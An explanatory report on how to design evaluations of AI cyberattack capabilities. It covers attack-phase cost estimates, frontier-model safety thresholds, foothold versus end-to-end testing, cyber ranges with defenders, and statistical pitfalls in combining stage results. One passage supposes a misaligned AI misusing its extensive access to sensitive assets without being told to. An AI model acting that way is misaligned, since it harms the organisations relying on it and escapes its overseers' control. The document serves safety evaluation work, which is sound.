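Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) examines which phases of an attack AI could make cheaper. Ten of Google's security experts considered thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, NotPetya and the Equifax breach, and estimated the days of work and other expenses needed to repeat each of seven phases without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars and called any phase that needed at least 10% of an attack's resources a bottleneck.

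On average, weaponisation (building the exploit or malware) took 36% of the resources, reconnaissance 19%, exploitation 10% and delivery 8%. These four phases, which normally come before a lasting foothold, add up to 73%. A test that starts inside counts entry as taking no resources, both with and without AI, so its result excludes any saving there.

The true share for entry is probably lower than 73%, because weaponisation can include malware that the attacker uses only after getting in, and Rodriguez and colleagues list a method of stealing passwords inside a Windows domain under exploitation. With only thirteen cases, a single case can also shift the averages substantially. SolarWinds alone raises the average cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000.

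The researchers chose these attacks for their exceptional impact, so the figures are most relevant to state services and groups with a fixed target. They have little relevance to a ransomware affiliate who buys access for $439. Google DeepMind (2025) connects the cost work to the company's safety framework, because cheaper attacks could happen on a larger scale. To apply this work to ransomware, researchers would need the same estimates for ordinary attacks, with purchased access as one option.

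### Frameworks without a matching threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has no threshold for hacking. Its four thresholds cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. No hacking test can show or rule out a level that the policy doesn't contain. (Anthropic handles legal requirements, such as those of California's SB 53, in separate documents, which may cover hacking.)

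As recently as February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed a hacking threshold for Anthropic that included "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions". A test on a range without defenders could not have shown that a model had reached that threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI implies a starting position inside the network. It concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, at first mostly within AI companies. Because these systems already have access, assumed breach is the right design, provided that the test gives the AI its real permissions and also checks whether it would misuse them without being told to.

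Some thresholds on the Forum's list are more specific. Meta's first is the automated end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network with good protection, such as full patching and multifactor login. Multifactor login is mostly a barrier to getting in, so a test that supplied a working session would skip part of what Meta describes. Amazon specifies the attacker, a moderately skilled person with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking.

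### Designs that vary the start

In paired runs, the same AI attacks the same network with and without a foothold, as in the Cyber Weapon Index. The difference in results shows how much the foothold helped. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 per run in Zero Energy. At that rate, 50 runs of each kind would cost about $17,000, which is cheap compared with five months of building. A bigger problem is that the testers decide how hard it is to get in. One easy entrance would make the foothold look almost useless, so the testers need either a network with several entrances of different difficulty or several networks.

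Testers could also choose starting positions in proportion to what brokers sell. As an invented example, suppose an AI takes over the domain in 30% of runs from a domain user account, 40% from a local administrator account and 95% from a domain administrator account. Its overall success rate is 55% when weighted by the shares in Rapid7's study of late 2025. The rate falls to 36% with the previous study's share of domain administrator accounts, which was 5.5% instead of 32.1%.

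The AI is no worse in the second calculation. Testers would do better to test each starting position equally often, publish the separate results and then calculate the weighted average. Anyone could then update the average when new listings appear, without repeating the test.

Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI's ranges assumed initial access because there are many ways to get it and AISI wanted to know what an AI could do next. Ranges with defenders take the most resources to build. Ordinary hacking puzzles run on a few linked containers (lightweight packages of software), but a realistic range needs several operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network, and monitoring tools set up as a company would set them up. Ghanem says the people who can build all this are usually busy defending real networks.

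In April 2026, AISI announced plans for ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Human defenders would raise the cost considerably. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs in Zero Energy, at about 15 hours each, would have needed roughly 185 hours of monitoring, or twice that with two people on duty. The defenders would also learn the attacker's habits from run to run, so the testers would need new defenders or new networks.

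A cheaper option is to record the alerts and estimate afterwards when a security team would have stepped in. This can show how noisy an AI is, but not how it would react after losing an account.

### Why multiplying stage results can mislead

The design that takes the least work reuses existing results. Testers multiply the chance of getting in, taken from one test, by the chance of takeover once inside, taken from another. This formula is correct, but the chance of takeover has to apply to the networks the attacker actually gets into, and a separate takeover test may have used different ones.

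Suppose half of all companies neglect both their outer and inner defences, and half are well run:

| Type of company | Chance of entry | Chance of takeover once inside | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Well run | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Average | 21% | 45% | 16.1% |

Multiplying the two averages gives about 9.5%, well below the true 16.1%. Nearly all the successful entries are at neglected companies, where takeover is easy too. Among the companies the AI gets into, its chance of takeover is 77%, not 45%. (The percentages are invented.)

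Information found in one stage can also help in the next. Ghanem gives the example of a document in one part of a network that reveals how other parts work. An AI that found such a document while breaking in would start the takeover with an advantage it wouldn't have if the takeover were tested separately.

Multiplying can also overstate the AI's chances, for example if it usually gets in through an isolated web server but the takeover test starts on an employee's laptop. If testers know only the two averages in the table and not how the stages are linked, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 21%.

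Testers can avoid the problem by letting the AI attempt a takeover after each successful entry. If entries are rare, they can save a copy of the network when the AI gets in and run several takeover attempts from it, though ten runs from one copy still cover only one foothold. They can also sort companies into types and multiply within each type, which gives the right answer in the table. For an attacker with a fixed target, only the row for the target's type of company matters.

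### Describing the start in a test report

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to state the assumptions in their threat models, including the attacker's skill and the tools and resources that an attack requires. A test report should likewise describe the starting position, including network location, accounts, machines, tools, information and defenders, and specify which attacker would be in that position and how they would have got there. If a mistake gave the AI more than the testers intended, as in Zero Energy, the report should state this next to the success rate.

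A description of the starting point can be short and contain nothing that would help a criminal, as in this example: "The AI started on its own Kali Linux machine, connected to the office network through a VPN, with one domain user account and no administrator rights. It had internet access and 100 million tokens. Nobody monitored the network, and the account could not expire. This represents an affiliate who has bought a VPN login, but not anyone who would first have to break in."

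The report should also give results separately for each starting position and use "end-to-end" only for attacks that start outside the network. "From foothold to domain control" describes the others more clearly.
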